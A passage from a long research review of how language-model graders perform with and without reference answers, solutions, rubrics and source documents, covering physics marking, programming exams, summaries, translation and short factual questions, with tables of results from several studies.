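All five models still accepted two answers, which show what a solution leaves out. One question asks for the force on a cork, and the official answer is 5,760 N. GPT-3.5 instead calculated the force on the base of the jug, 5,882 N, and the graders may have taken the 2% difference for rounding. The other question asks for a fair way to compare a hot water bottle with a heated seed pack. The solution gives an example of a good answer but no limit on how vague an answer can be and still get the mark.

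GPT-5.5, a newer model, made the same kind of mistake on harder physics. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, used it to mark 520 handwritten submissions from India's Physics Olympiad programme and a university quantum mechanics exam. It had the official solutions and marking schemes throughout, and its total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, but in the first round its average mark was higher than the examiners' in every exam.

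One Olympiad question asked for a graph of temperature against entropy for an engine cycle, with half a point for the correct shape. The solution showed the right curve, but GPT-5.5 often gave the half point to curves that bent the wrong way. When the researchers added the required curvature to the marking scheme, the model stopped making this mistake in the cases they had identified. With a more explicit scheme for a three-mark quantum computing question, the average difference from the official mark fell from 1.1 to 0.4. The researchers picked these questions because they had seen large disagreements on them, so the improvement on an ordinary question would probably be smaller.

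Under-crediting has a different cause. A solution usually shows one acceptable answer, and the grader has to decide which others are equivalent. One question is how much longer a 100.0 m soccer field is than a 100.0-yard American football field. The official answer is 9.4 yards. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards, which is correct and more precise, but all five models gave it zero. Yeadon and colleagues report this case in their account of blind marking, so the solution did not cause the error. The solution would not help, though, because it doesn't specify how much rounding to allow, and a grader that compares digits would have a new reason to reject the answer.

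Estimates are even harder to mark. One question is how many books fit in a library with 3,500 m² of floor, shelves eight high and corridors 1.5 m wide, if each book is 4 cm thick. If each double-sided row of shelves, with its corridor, takes up 2 m of width, the floor holds 1,750 m of rows, which give 28,000 m of shelf and room for 700,000 books. A width of 2.3 m gives about 600,000, which is the official answer. Both answers are reasonable, and a human marker will accept either.

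Language models also give correct work too little credit outside physics. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) found that models penalised students for file names that differed from the reference solution, even when the students had correctly created those files in an earlier question. Human markers normally allow for this. In *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024), four graduate students marked physics solutions with a marking scheme that showed one method for each answer. They had to check other methods themselves and decide how much precision to require.

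A school that cannot supply solutions can catch many of the errors models make when marking without them by comparing several models' marks. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers on which the five models disagreed most contained 59% of the total error. If humans marked those answers correctly, the error on the rest would be 0.065, lower than the error of the models' averaged mark when they had the solution. This method cannot catch the 13 over-credited answers described above, because all five models agreed on them.

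### False solutions

With a false solution, the average error on the 652 fully correct answers rose to 0.474, so these answers lost nearly half their marks. On five longer questions, all five models gave zero to an entirely correct answer. Rank-order agreement fell much less, to 0.77 for the averaged mark, probably because the remaining marks were enough to keep most correct answers above the wrong ones.

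Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference rather than check the physics. But the prompt instructed the models to compare each answer with the solution and to mark strictly. It allowed credit for a correct alternative method, but did not mention that the solution itself might be wrong. A grader that followed these instructions would reject a correct answer whose result differed from the false solution's, even if it had detected the mistake. Because the graders returned only a number, the experiment cannot show whether they failed to detect the mistakes or detected them and followed the instructions anyway.

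In both cases, students will lose marks if the official solution contains an error, and using several graders gives little protection when they all receive the same solution.

### Graders that work out the answer first

Giving the grader solutions cut the error of the averaged mark by about a third, even though current models can answer nearly all of these questions. This suggests that blind grading has some other weakness besides the model's inability to solve the problem. The output format is a likely explanation, since a grader that must return a number at once has no room to do the calculation.

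An additional test with DeepSeek supports this. The researchers ran the model as before, then again with an instruction to reason step by step before giving the mark. They also tried DeepSeek-Reasoner, a version that reasons at length before it answers.

| Grader | Blind | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mark only | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, step by step | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.253 |
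| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.391 |

When DeepSeek marked without a solution, step-by-step reasoning reduced its error about as much as giving it the correct solution did. Adding the correct solution to the reasoning reduced the error by a further 0.042, compared with 0.073 without the reasoning. Reasoning also made the false solutions less harmful.

DeepSeek-Reasoner did worse with the correct solution than without it. Yeadon and colleagues write that a correct solution improved accuracy in both of the additional set-ups, but their figures for the Reasoner contradict this. They suggest that the model uses its reasoning to compare answers more closely with the solution, which would make it more rigid. That would also explain why false solutions misled it most, but nobody has tested the idea directly. One model is too little evidence that solutions harm reasoning graders in general.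 But many current models reason before they answer, and they would probably gain less from solutions on these questions than the graders in the main experiment did.

### Strict instructions and a test on programming exams

Only the prompts with a solution included an instruction to grade strictly, which could explain part of the gain from correct solutions too. A stricter grader accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects more right ones, and the results in the unanimous cases resemble this pattern.

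But strictness probably didn't produce most of the gain. Strictness alone should also have lowered the marks of the correct answers, yet the error on those rose by only 0.005, while the error on the others fell by about 0.11. The grader needed information about which answers were correct to lower the marks of the wrong ones while barely changing the rest.

The closest thing to a replication uses programming exams. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used language models to grade the work of 570 students on a computer vision exam worth 35 marks. Two human graders had marked each student independently. For five models, the researchers removed the reference solution from the prompt but kept the rubric and all the instructions. The table gives the average error in marks and the bias, which is how far the model's marks were above (+) or below (−)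 the human average.

| Grader | Error with solution | Error without | Bias with solution | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 4.13 | −1.78 | +3.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (about 100 students) | 1.23 | 1.63 | −0.18 | +0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.68 | 4.29 | −4.84 | +2.16 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 3.60 | −2.70 | +1.29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 3.12 | −7.35 | −1.56 |

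All five models gave lower marks when they had the solution. This supports the finding from physics that a solution makes graders less generous, and here the effect cannot be due to a change in instructions. But the lower marks were more accurate only for the two Gemini models, while the three Qwen models became far too harsh. In its explanations, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often penalised students for using different variable names or a different order of layers from the solution.

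The effect also varied between exams. On a machine learning exam at the same university, removing the solution raised Gemini Flash-Lite's error from 7.53 to 12.46 marks out of about 65, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's barely changed (4.57 to 4.73). A solution therefore helps most on exams where the grader would otherwise be too generous. These results measure what a solution adds to a rubric, so they do not directly test the gain over blind marking.

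Habibullah and colleagues also measured the effect of strictness alone. They told graders to award the lowest mark they could defend and never to give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. GPT-5.5's bias on the computer vision exam went from −1.65 to −4.25 marks, and Claude Opus 5's from −3.24 to −5.02. These instructions were much harsher than those in the physics experiment, but a milder request for rigour also lowered Gemini Flash-Lite's marks, by about 1.2 on average, so strictness probably had some effect in the physics experiment too. The researchers did not try removing the solution for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5, so the size of the gain is unknown for the newest of these models.

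The physics result also may not hold for students' work, because GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Its mistakes often come in fluent, well-formatted answers with sensible units, which blind graders tend to accept. Students may make messier mistakes that are easier to spot, in which case a solution would add less. They may also use methods or wording further from the solution, which would increase under-crediting. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found mild over-marking of imperfect handwritten work too, so over-marking is not confined to answers written by AI.

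### Essays that human markers cannot rank

In a much less clear-cut task from the same physics department, Yeadon and colleagues had the models mark scripts of five short essays each on the history and philosophy of physics, some written by students and some by AI. Five human markers had scored every script out of 100. The models marked blind, with a content scheme (a guide to the material and ideas an essay might include), or with the scheme and graded examples. Because all three prompts told the models to be strict, that instruction cannot explain differences between the conditions.

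| Information given | Average mark | Error of averaged mark | Rank-order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Content scheme | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Scheme and graded examples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The human average was 66.3, so the models were about 14 marks too harsh when blind. The content scheme barely changed this, reducing GPT-5.2's error from 11.0 to 8.7 but raising Grok's from 9.6 to 14.5. The graded examples cut the error by three quarters but did not detectably improve ranking.

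A model could get most of this improvement by learning from the examples that nearly every script earns a mark in the 60s. The researchers chose examples from the 5th to the 95th percentile of human marks, but the examples' average marks ran only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, or 61 to 71 out of 100. If the marks follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100. A grader that gave every script the average mark would then be wrong by about 2.4 marks on average, less than the 3.2 that the models achieved with the examples.

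The human markers did not agree on the ranking either. The average correlation between two of them was 0.054, and their marks for the same script differed by 6.8 on average. This limits how well any grader can appear to do. Averaging several markers removes some of the noise, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* markers whose marks correlate at *r*:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

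For five markers and a correlation of 0.054, the reliability of the human average is 0.27 / 1.216, or about 0.22. A perfect grader could expect a correlation with that average of at most the square root of 0.22, about 0.47. Only 55 scripts remained after the researchers set aside the examples, so each measured correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.27. If a rubric had substantially improved the models' ranking, the study could easily have missed it.

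When DeepSeek marked the essays repeatedly, its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 or higher, so it was applying a fairly stable standard. Its rankings correlated with the human ranking at only 0.15 when it marked blind and −0.03 when it had the scheme. The human marks were too unreliable to show whether DeepSeek's standard was a good one.

The results were very different for scientific plots from the department's laboratory course. Three models given only a general scale from 0 to 5 and no solution ranked the plots much as the human markers did, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91. A plot has features that markers can check, such as labelled axes and sensible units, and the human markers agreed well on these.

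More explicit criteria can also make human marks more reliable. Pathak and colleagues cite a study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors scored 20 written physics answers. On answers of middling quality, the instructors' agreement was 0.28 with a holistic rubric and 0.89 with a checklist, where 1 is perfect agreement. Essay researchers would need human agreement closer to 0.89 before they could measure what a marking scheme or a set of examples adds to a grader's judgement.

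## Why a reference answer helps with factual questions and harms with summaries

With the finance and physics questions, a reference answer replaced work that a good enough grader could have done itself. Other errors can be found only by comparing the answer with a particular document, so a grader that has never seen the document can't find them by reasoning harder. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), from the company Hosho, tested the idea that graders miss errors because they lack information in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, using seven public datasets. They kept the model, prompt and scoring the same and changed only the material that the grader saw. A reference answer improved grading on questions that have one right answer but made it worse on news summaries.

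### An error that the answer doesn't reveal

One example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked how much people typically pay to add a second floor to a house. The AI system found three passages but replied that it could not determine the cost from them. One passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $500, so the annotators marked the reply as wrong. Kumar and colleagues showed a grader the reply alone in three runs, and it found no error. When the grader also had the passages, it flagged the reply and cited the price range.

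The reply would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about cost. A grader that sees only the reply reads the same words in either case, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts. The general form of this limit is the data-processing inequality: processing a text cannot add information about something else that the text did not already carry. If S is the source, X is what the grader reads and V is its verdict, then

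I(S; V) ≤ I(S; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A more capable model can use more of the information in X, but it can't exceed that limit.

The exception is parametric knowledge, which gives the grader a second source of information. If the reply had put the cost at $5 per square foot, a model whose training covered building prices could have rejected it without the passages. But the actual reply makes a claim about what the passages contain, which general information about building prices can't verify. The limit therefore matters most when an answer has to agree with a particular document, and least when it states a well-known fact. Kumar and colleagues did not estimate the quantities in the inequality, so the inequality doesn't predict the size of the effect.

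### Cheap graders with the source and expensive ones without it

If the obstacle is missing information, a more capable model should not overcome it. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with two more capable models, the more expensive of which, Claude Opus 4.8, costs 10 to 17 times as much as Flash. They scored the graders on 300 RAGTruth answers by F1, which combines the share of marked errors that a grader finds with the share of its error reports that are correct.

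| Grader | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The cheapest grader with the source beat the most expensive one without it. Results were similar on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, which tests whether documents support claims. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Gemini scored 0.795 with the document.

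The graders' ability still mattered on RAGTruth when they had the source. Opus led Gemini by 0.14 with the source and by 0.02 without it. Three models are also too few to show that no grader could do better without the source, and stronger models have since appeared.

Giving the grader the source text does not always help. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors the grader found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when it had the source sentence.

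The grader also needs the right document. It made 7.5 false accusations per error-free answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source from another RAGTruth item. By contrast, in the finance experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, a reference answer from another question did little harm overall.

### Questions with one right answer

For questions with a single right answer, Kumar and colleagues used 500 pairs from the HaluEval dataset, each with a right answer and an invented one to the same question. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every answer using either the question alone, the question and the background text that contains the answer, or the question and the reference answer.

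| Additional material | Balanced accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.645 | 83% | 54% |
| Source text | 0.852 | 85% | 15% |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 88% | 4% |

Here the grader was more accurate with the reference answer than with the source. The reference answer contains the fact that the verdict depends on, so the grader doesn't have to find it in a longer text. With both, the grader reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.90, slightly lower than with the reference answer alone.

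Kumar and colleagues point out that part of this advantage comes from word matching, because right answers in this dataset repeat the reference and the grader can accept them by matching words. Wrong answers give a fairer comparison, and graders with the reference caught only 3 percentage points more of them than graders with the source. About three quarters of the reference's lead in balanced accuracy came from the right answers. The researchers ran this test after their planned experiments, but two repetitions gave nearly the same figures.

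The score of 0.645 is also a weak baseline. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question and showed only the answer, balanced accuracy rose to 0.790, because the grader flagged 20% of right answers instead of 54%. They suggest that the grader, when shown the question, relied on its own answer as if it were a reference, much as the finance graders relied on their own wrong answers. But the two prompts were also worded differently, so the cause is uncertain.

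### Summaries with a correct reference

FRANK is a dataset of machine-written news summaries in which people labeled each sentence as factually correct or incorrect. It also includes a human-written summary of every article. Kumar and colleagues used 310 of the machine-written summaries, with 320 incorrect sentences and 312 correct ones, and gave the grader the human-written summary as a reference.

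| Additional material | Balanced accuracy | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 93% | 80% | 0.544 |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 95% | 85% | 0.535 |
| Article | 0.769 | 84% | 31% | 0.739 |
| Article and reference | 0.618 | 93% | 70% | 0.579 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are faulty. Giving the grader the article raised precision by 0.195, and adding the reference then lowered it by 0.160, which removed 82% of the gain. With the reference, the grader flagged more of the faulty sentences than it had with the article alone, but it also flagged more sentences without faults, which caused the entire drop in precision.

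Kumar and colleagues think this happened because a reference summary can leave out true facts. Suppose an article reports that a council has closed a bridge for £4 million of repairs, and mentions that the bridge opened in 1932. The reference summary gives only the closure and the cost. If another summary includes the opening date, a grader that looks for support in the reference finds none and flags the sentence, even though it is true.

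A reference answer to a factual question rules out every other answer. If the question is when the bridge opened and the reference gives 1932, any other year is wrong. A reference summary leaves out some true statements, so contradicting it is a sign of error, but including something it omits is not. A grader that treats both as errors will reject true sentences.

The grader's failure to use the article when it had both texts is harder to explain. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for a supporting passage, but they did not test this interpretation separately. With both texts, the grader flagged 70% of sound sentences, which is closer to the 85% it flagged with the reference alone than to the 31% it flagged with the article alone.

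Without a source, these graders flagged too many errors, whereas the blind graders of mathematics and physics accepted too many wrong answers. The task may explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues asked the graders to list errors, told them which types to look for and, for the summaries, counted every complaint that appeared in any of three runs. With this setup, a grader is more likely to report errors that aren't there than if it only had to give a mark.

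### How far to trust the summary result

The evidence that a reference beside the article does harm is fairly strong for this dataset, since two further runs gave balanced accuracies of 0.619 and 0.627. It is less clear whether a reference alone is worse than nothing. When a second language model matched each complaint to a sentence, the rise in false accusations was within noise (p = 0.133). Under a stricter method based on quoted words, it was just significant (p = 0.047). Nobody checked the matching by hand, and the result rests on one dataset and one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

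Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions, each with a numerical threshold, before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failures were attempts to predict results on individual items from information-theoretic quantities, so they count mainly against the theory. Both predictions about reference summaries held, but the researchers had already seen the results for the article alone when they wrote those two. They also kept all the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

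### Evidence from other open-ended tasks

Other researchers have found both gains and losses. In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score four kinds of text with and without a human-written reference. The table gives Kendall's correlation with human scores, another measure of rank-order agreement, and the average similarity between the reference and the answers, where higher means closer.

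| Task | Similarity to the reference | Without reference | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Descriptions of data | 59 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Summaries | 24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Endings for stories | 13 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

References helped most where answers were most like them and did harm where the resemblance was weakest, although the descriptions of data don't fit this pattern. Results for summaries hardly changed, a smaller effect than the loss Kumar and colleagues found. This may be because a score for general quality depends less on individual sentences than a search for factual errors does.

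One case from *RevisEval* illustrates this mechanism. The task was to assign the words "Happy, Joyful" to the correct word group, and one response was "Emotions". The reference answer classed the words as synonyms, and GPT-4 faulted the response for not saying "synonyms", although the instruction did not require that term.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this by having GPT-4 improve the answer it was about to score and using the improved version as the reference. This reference keeps the answer's choice of content, so differences between the two are more likely to be faults in the answer. For stories, this raised the correlation from 0.18 with a human reference to 0.25, which was only slightly higher than with no reference.

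*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the shared-standard problem because its human annotators never saw the reference. They chose the better of two responses to each instruction. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the graders agreed with the annotators, before and after the graders received a human-written response.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
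| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8 → 73.0 | 54.8 → 63.1 | 63.6 → 67.8 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 → 62.5 | 60.0 → 60.1 | 65.5 → 65.5 |
| Summaries | 68.0 → 66.9 | 53.3 → 59.0 | 61.9 → 64.4 |
| Writing, such as poems | 64.1 → 70.3 | 66.6 → 65.6 | 63.9 → 63.1 |

A reference answer helped all three graders on questions about a supplied text, but did not noticeably help any of them on brainstorming. It also helped two of the three on summaries and Llama on free writing, so having many acceptable answers does not by itself make a reference harmful.

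The instructions given to the grader may account for some of the difference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 graders on pairs of responses, including summaries written to meet particular requests. Simply adding a reference raised average accuracy on the summaries from 70.2% to 70.7%. With a prompt that explained how to use the reference, accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 71.0% for the researchers' own prompt without a reference.

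That prompt also discouraged content that goes beyond the reference. Penalising such content caused the harm on FRANK, but it may have helped here because the human annotators judged how well a summary followed its instructions and could reasonably mark down extra material. Comparing two responses also gives some protection, because a grader that wrongly penalises both for extra facts may still choose the better one.

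### Different wording and different content

Translation seems to contradict the idea that references harm grading when a task has many acceptable answers. A sentence has many good translations, yet Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in the Source Language* that language models graded translations significantly more accurately when given a reference, but sometimes less accurately when given the original sentence. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports smaller gains from references, such as a rise in Kendall's correlation from 0.41 to 0.46 for fidelity.

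The likely reason is that good translations of a sentence differ in wording but share nearly all their content, whereas good summaries of an article can select different facts. A language model can recognize a paraphrase of the reference, but it can't use the reference to check whether a fact the reference omits is true.

A reference translation can still mislead when the original is ambiguous. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could refer to either man. If the reference says the proposal was Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity looks wrong even though it is more faithful to the original. They argue that the original should be the authority and the reference only additional evidence.

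Gain and colleagues tested programs trained to score translations. They took good translations and replaced either the original sentence or the reference with an unrelated one. For COMET, a widely used program, replacing the reference lowered the score about ten times as much as replacing the original. For two other programs, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.3. None of these is a prompted language model, but COMET shows the same reliance on the reference that Kumar and colleagues saw on FRANK.

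A single reference misses good answers more often in some tasks than in others. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) examined 1,730 corrections by a fine-tuned GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Language models and human experts judged 74% of them to be as good as the reference or better. A single reference can also miss good answers in subjects that seem to have definite ones, because of rounding in physics and alternative proofs in mathematics.

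Even short factual questions can have right answers that the reference list omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports 26 such answers. Graders that had only the references gave them average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders that also had facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, a grader that relied on the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. Matching the reference was therefore much better evidence of a right answer than failing to match was of a wrong one.

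Feng and colleagues based a grader on this difference. It accepts an answer that matches a reference unless it finds a material error in the answer. If there is no match, it checks the answer against retrieved facts. On new questions, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders, but it cost about four times as much as an ordinary language-model grader. On answers the dataset labeled correct, a simple comparison with the references was more accurate, so the extra step may not be worth the cost when the references are complete and up to date.

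## Factual questions with deliberately replaced reference answers

A wrong reference answer may contradict the grader's parametric knowledge. In the finance and physics experiments, graders with a wrong reference rejected many correct answers, which suggests that they relied on the reference over that knowledge. Lee and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern on short factual questions, where many graders rejected answers that plainly matched the reference, because the reference contradicted their parametric knowledge.

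### Four pairings of reference and answer

The researchers took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions about facts that change. They replaced each reference answer in two ways. A random replacement was another answer of the same type, such as a person or a date, from the same dataset. A plausible replacement was a wrong answer, written by GPT-5, that someone might give. They kept only replacements that conflicted with the graders' own answers.

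One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. The random replacement is Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible replacement is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. GPT-4o stated each answer in a sentence, and the researchers paired the sentences with both references.

| Reference | Answer to grade | Required verdict |
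|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon won it | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II won it | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon won it | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II won it | Correct |

The required verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference, so "accuracy" here measures how well a grader follows the reference, not how well it judges facts. A grader that rejects the last answer is counted as wrong, even though that answer gets the football fact wrong.

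Lee and colleagues summarise the results as a gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with replaced references

The subtraction removes mistakes that a grader also makes with the original references. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, often accepted plausible wrong answers to science questions even when the reference was right. Its accuracy was 73.2% with the original references and 64.0% with plausible replacements, so only 9.2 points of its error count towards the gap.

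### Results on science questions

The thirteen graders came from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The table shows results for eight of them on the science questions. "Think" marks versions of Qwen that reason at length before answering.

| Grader | Original references | Random replacements | Gap | Gap with plausible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 16.4 |
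| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 10.4 |

Most graders did worst on science. With random replacements, GPT-4o's gap was 37.3 points on the Google questions, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that models know scientific facts especially well, and that a "who" question still makes sense when one name replaces another.

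The way they matched replacements may also have contributed. The types used for matching cover names, dates and quantities, but not ordinary words such as "journalist". They probably don't cover many scientific terms either, so a random replacement could turn the reference into nonsense. Plausible replacements are closer to the errors in real answer keys, and they cut GPT-4o's gap on science by more than half.

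### Tracing the gap to parametric knowledge

A grader might fail with a replaced reference because it follows instructions poorly, regardless of its knowledge of the subject. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues selected questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the replacement. For example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the dataset has "separationism". The gap almost disappeared on the Google questions. The graders could therefore apply a replaced reference when it agreed with their own answer.

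But this test doesn't show that graders simply favour their own answers. On these questions the original reference contradicts the grader's answer, so a grader that favoured its own answer should have been clearly less accurate with the original references than with the replacements, but the two accuracies were nearly the same. This is probably because models tend to have little firm knowledge of questions they get wrong, and some of their answers, like "secularism", are close to the reference, so neither reference creates much of a conflict.

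Two other tests suggest that the strength of the knowledge matters. In one, the replacement was one of the 50 people in PopQA with the most Wikipedia views, such as Elizabeth II, or one of the 50 with the fewest. Every grader had a larger gap with the famous names. A model has enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a goalkeeper, but it may have none that rules out an obscure person.

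In the other test, the researchers grouped FreshQA questions by how quickly the facts change. The gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. These groups may differ in other ways, but an experiment on answering questions gives a similar result. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models news-style passages that supported a false answer. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer for 42.7% of questions about events before its knowledge cutoff and 92.0% of questions about later events.

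### Answers that must fit both

On the science questions, a grader that rejects every answer scores 50%, because half of the answers should pass. GPT-4o's 49.8% could therefore result from consistently accepting an answer only if it fits both the reference and the model's parametric knowledge. When the two conflict, no answer can fit both, so a grader following this rule would reject every answer.

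We can test this idea with the breakdown by pairing. The first four rows of the table show what simple rules would produce with a replaced reference, and the remaining rows show what the graders did on science questions with random replacements.

| Rule or grader | Accepts the true answer, which contradicts the reference | Accepts the false answer, which matches the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the reference | 0% | 100% |
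| Follow parametric knowledge | 100% | 0% |
| Answer must fit both | 0% | 0% |
| Fitting either is enough | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 76.0% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 25.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% |

Six of the thirteen models come close to accepting an answer only when it fits both the reference and their own knowledge: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-3-30B and the two smallest Qwen models without extended reasoning. Of the other seven, GPT-5 follows the reference, and Qwen-3-4B-think usually accepts an answer that fits either source. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B lean towards their own knowledge, which is why their accuracy falls well below 50%.

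The rule also holds less well when the conflict is milder. When the replacement reference answers were plausible, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the false answers that matched the reference and still rejected 93.7% of the true ones, which is closer to following the reference.

This breakdown resolves the apparent contradiction with the physics results. Yeadon and colleagues tested only the case in the first column when they paired a correct answer with a false solution. GPT-4o would appear to follow the reference there, because it rejects most true answers that contradict the reference. It appears not to follow the reference only in the second column, where the answer repeats the reference's error. GPT-3.5 wrote the physics answers independently of the false solutions, so an answer would contain the same error only by chance. The physics experiment therefore can't distinguish graders that follow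 the reference from graders that also require the answer to be true. The experiment with wrong finance references has much the same limit.

The physics graders were also newer models, and they may have followed the solution, as GPT-5 does here. Because they had to grade immediately, they may also have had no result of their own to compare with a false solution. Giving the physics graders answers with the same error as the false solution would show which rule they use.

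### Changing the prompt

The standard prompt in these experiments was a widely used one from OpenAI. It tells the grader to compare the answer with a "gold target" but doesn't explain what to do if the target is false, so a grader that rejects a false answer has not clearly disobeyed it. Lee and colleagues therefore tried four other prompts on GPT-4o. The table gives the gap in percentage points on two of the question sets.

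| Prompt | Science, random | Science, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with replaced references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason step by step | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The second prompt included a warning that the reference might differ from GPT-4o's own knowledge and an instruction not to use outside knowledge. This reduced the gap on all four question sets, but the gap on science was still 34.1 points, down from 48.7. The remaining gap is stronger evidence than the original one that GPT-4o failed to follow the reference, because the second prompt specified which source to use.

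Examples did little to reduce the gap and in some cases increased it, even though one showed the goalkeeper question with the answer "Joyce John II" graded correct because it matched the replaced reference.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible replacements on every question set. With random replacements, it increased the gap on three sets, most of all on science, but reduced it on PopQA. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one under random replacement. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to override the reference. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the answer gave Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and that the enemy was Shere Khan, and it rejected the answer. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a reference is absurd,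 so the model is less likely to follow it.

Newer models may respond more strongly to instructions about which source to use. Lai and Huang compared two prompts. One told models to settle conflicts by giving the answer they believed correct, and the other told them to check the passage and then answer from it or abstain. On questions about older events, switching to the second prompt raised the share of false answers from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model. The models were answering questions, not grading, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result suggests that a clear instruction to use only the reference could work better on current graders than it did on GPT-4o.

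### Whether more capable graders have the same problem

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as graders become more capable. Their evidence supports this if capability is measured by size. On science questions with random replacements, the gap for Qwen 2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 49.3 at 32 billion and 57.6 at 72 billion. A larger model stores more facts, so more of them can conflict with the reference. But the gap for Llama 3.1 fell from 48.0 points at 8 billion parameters to 41.1 at 70 billion.

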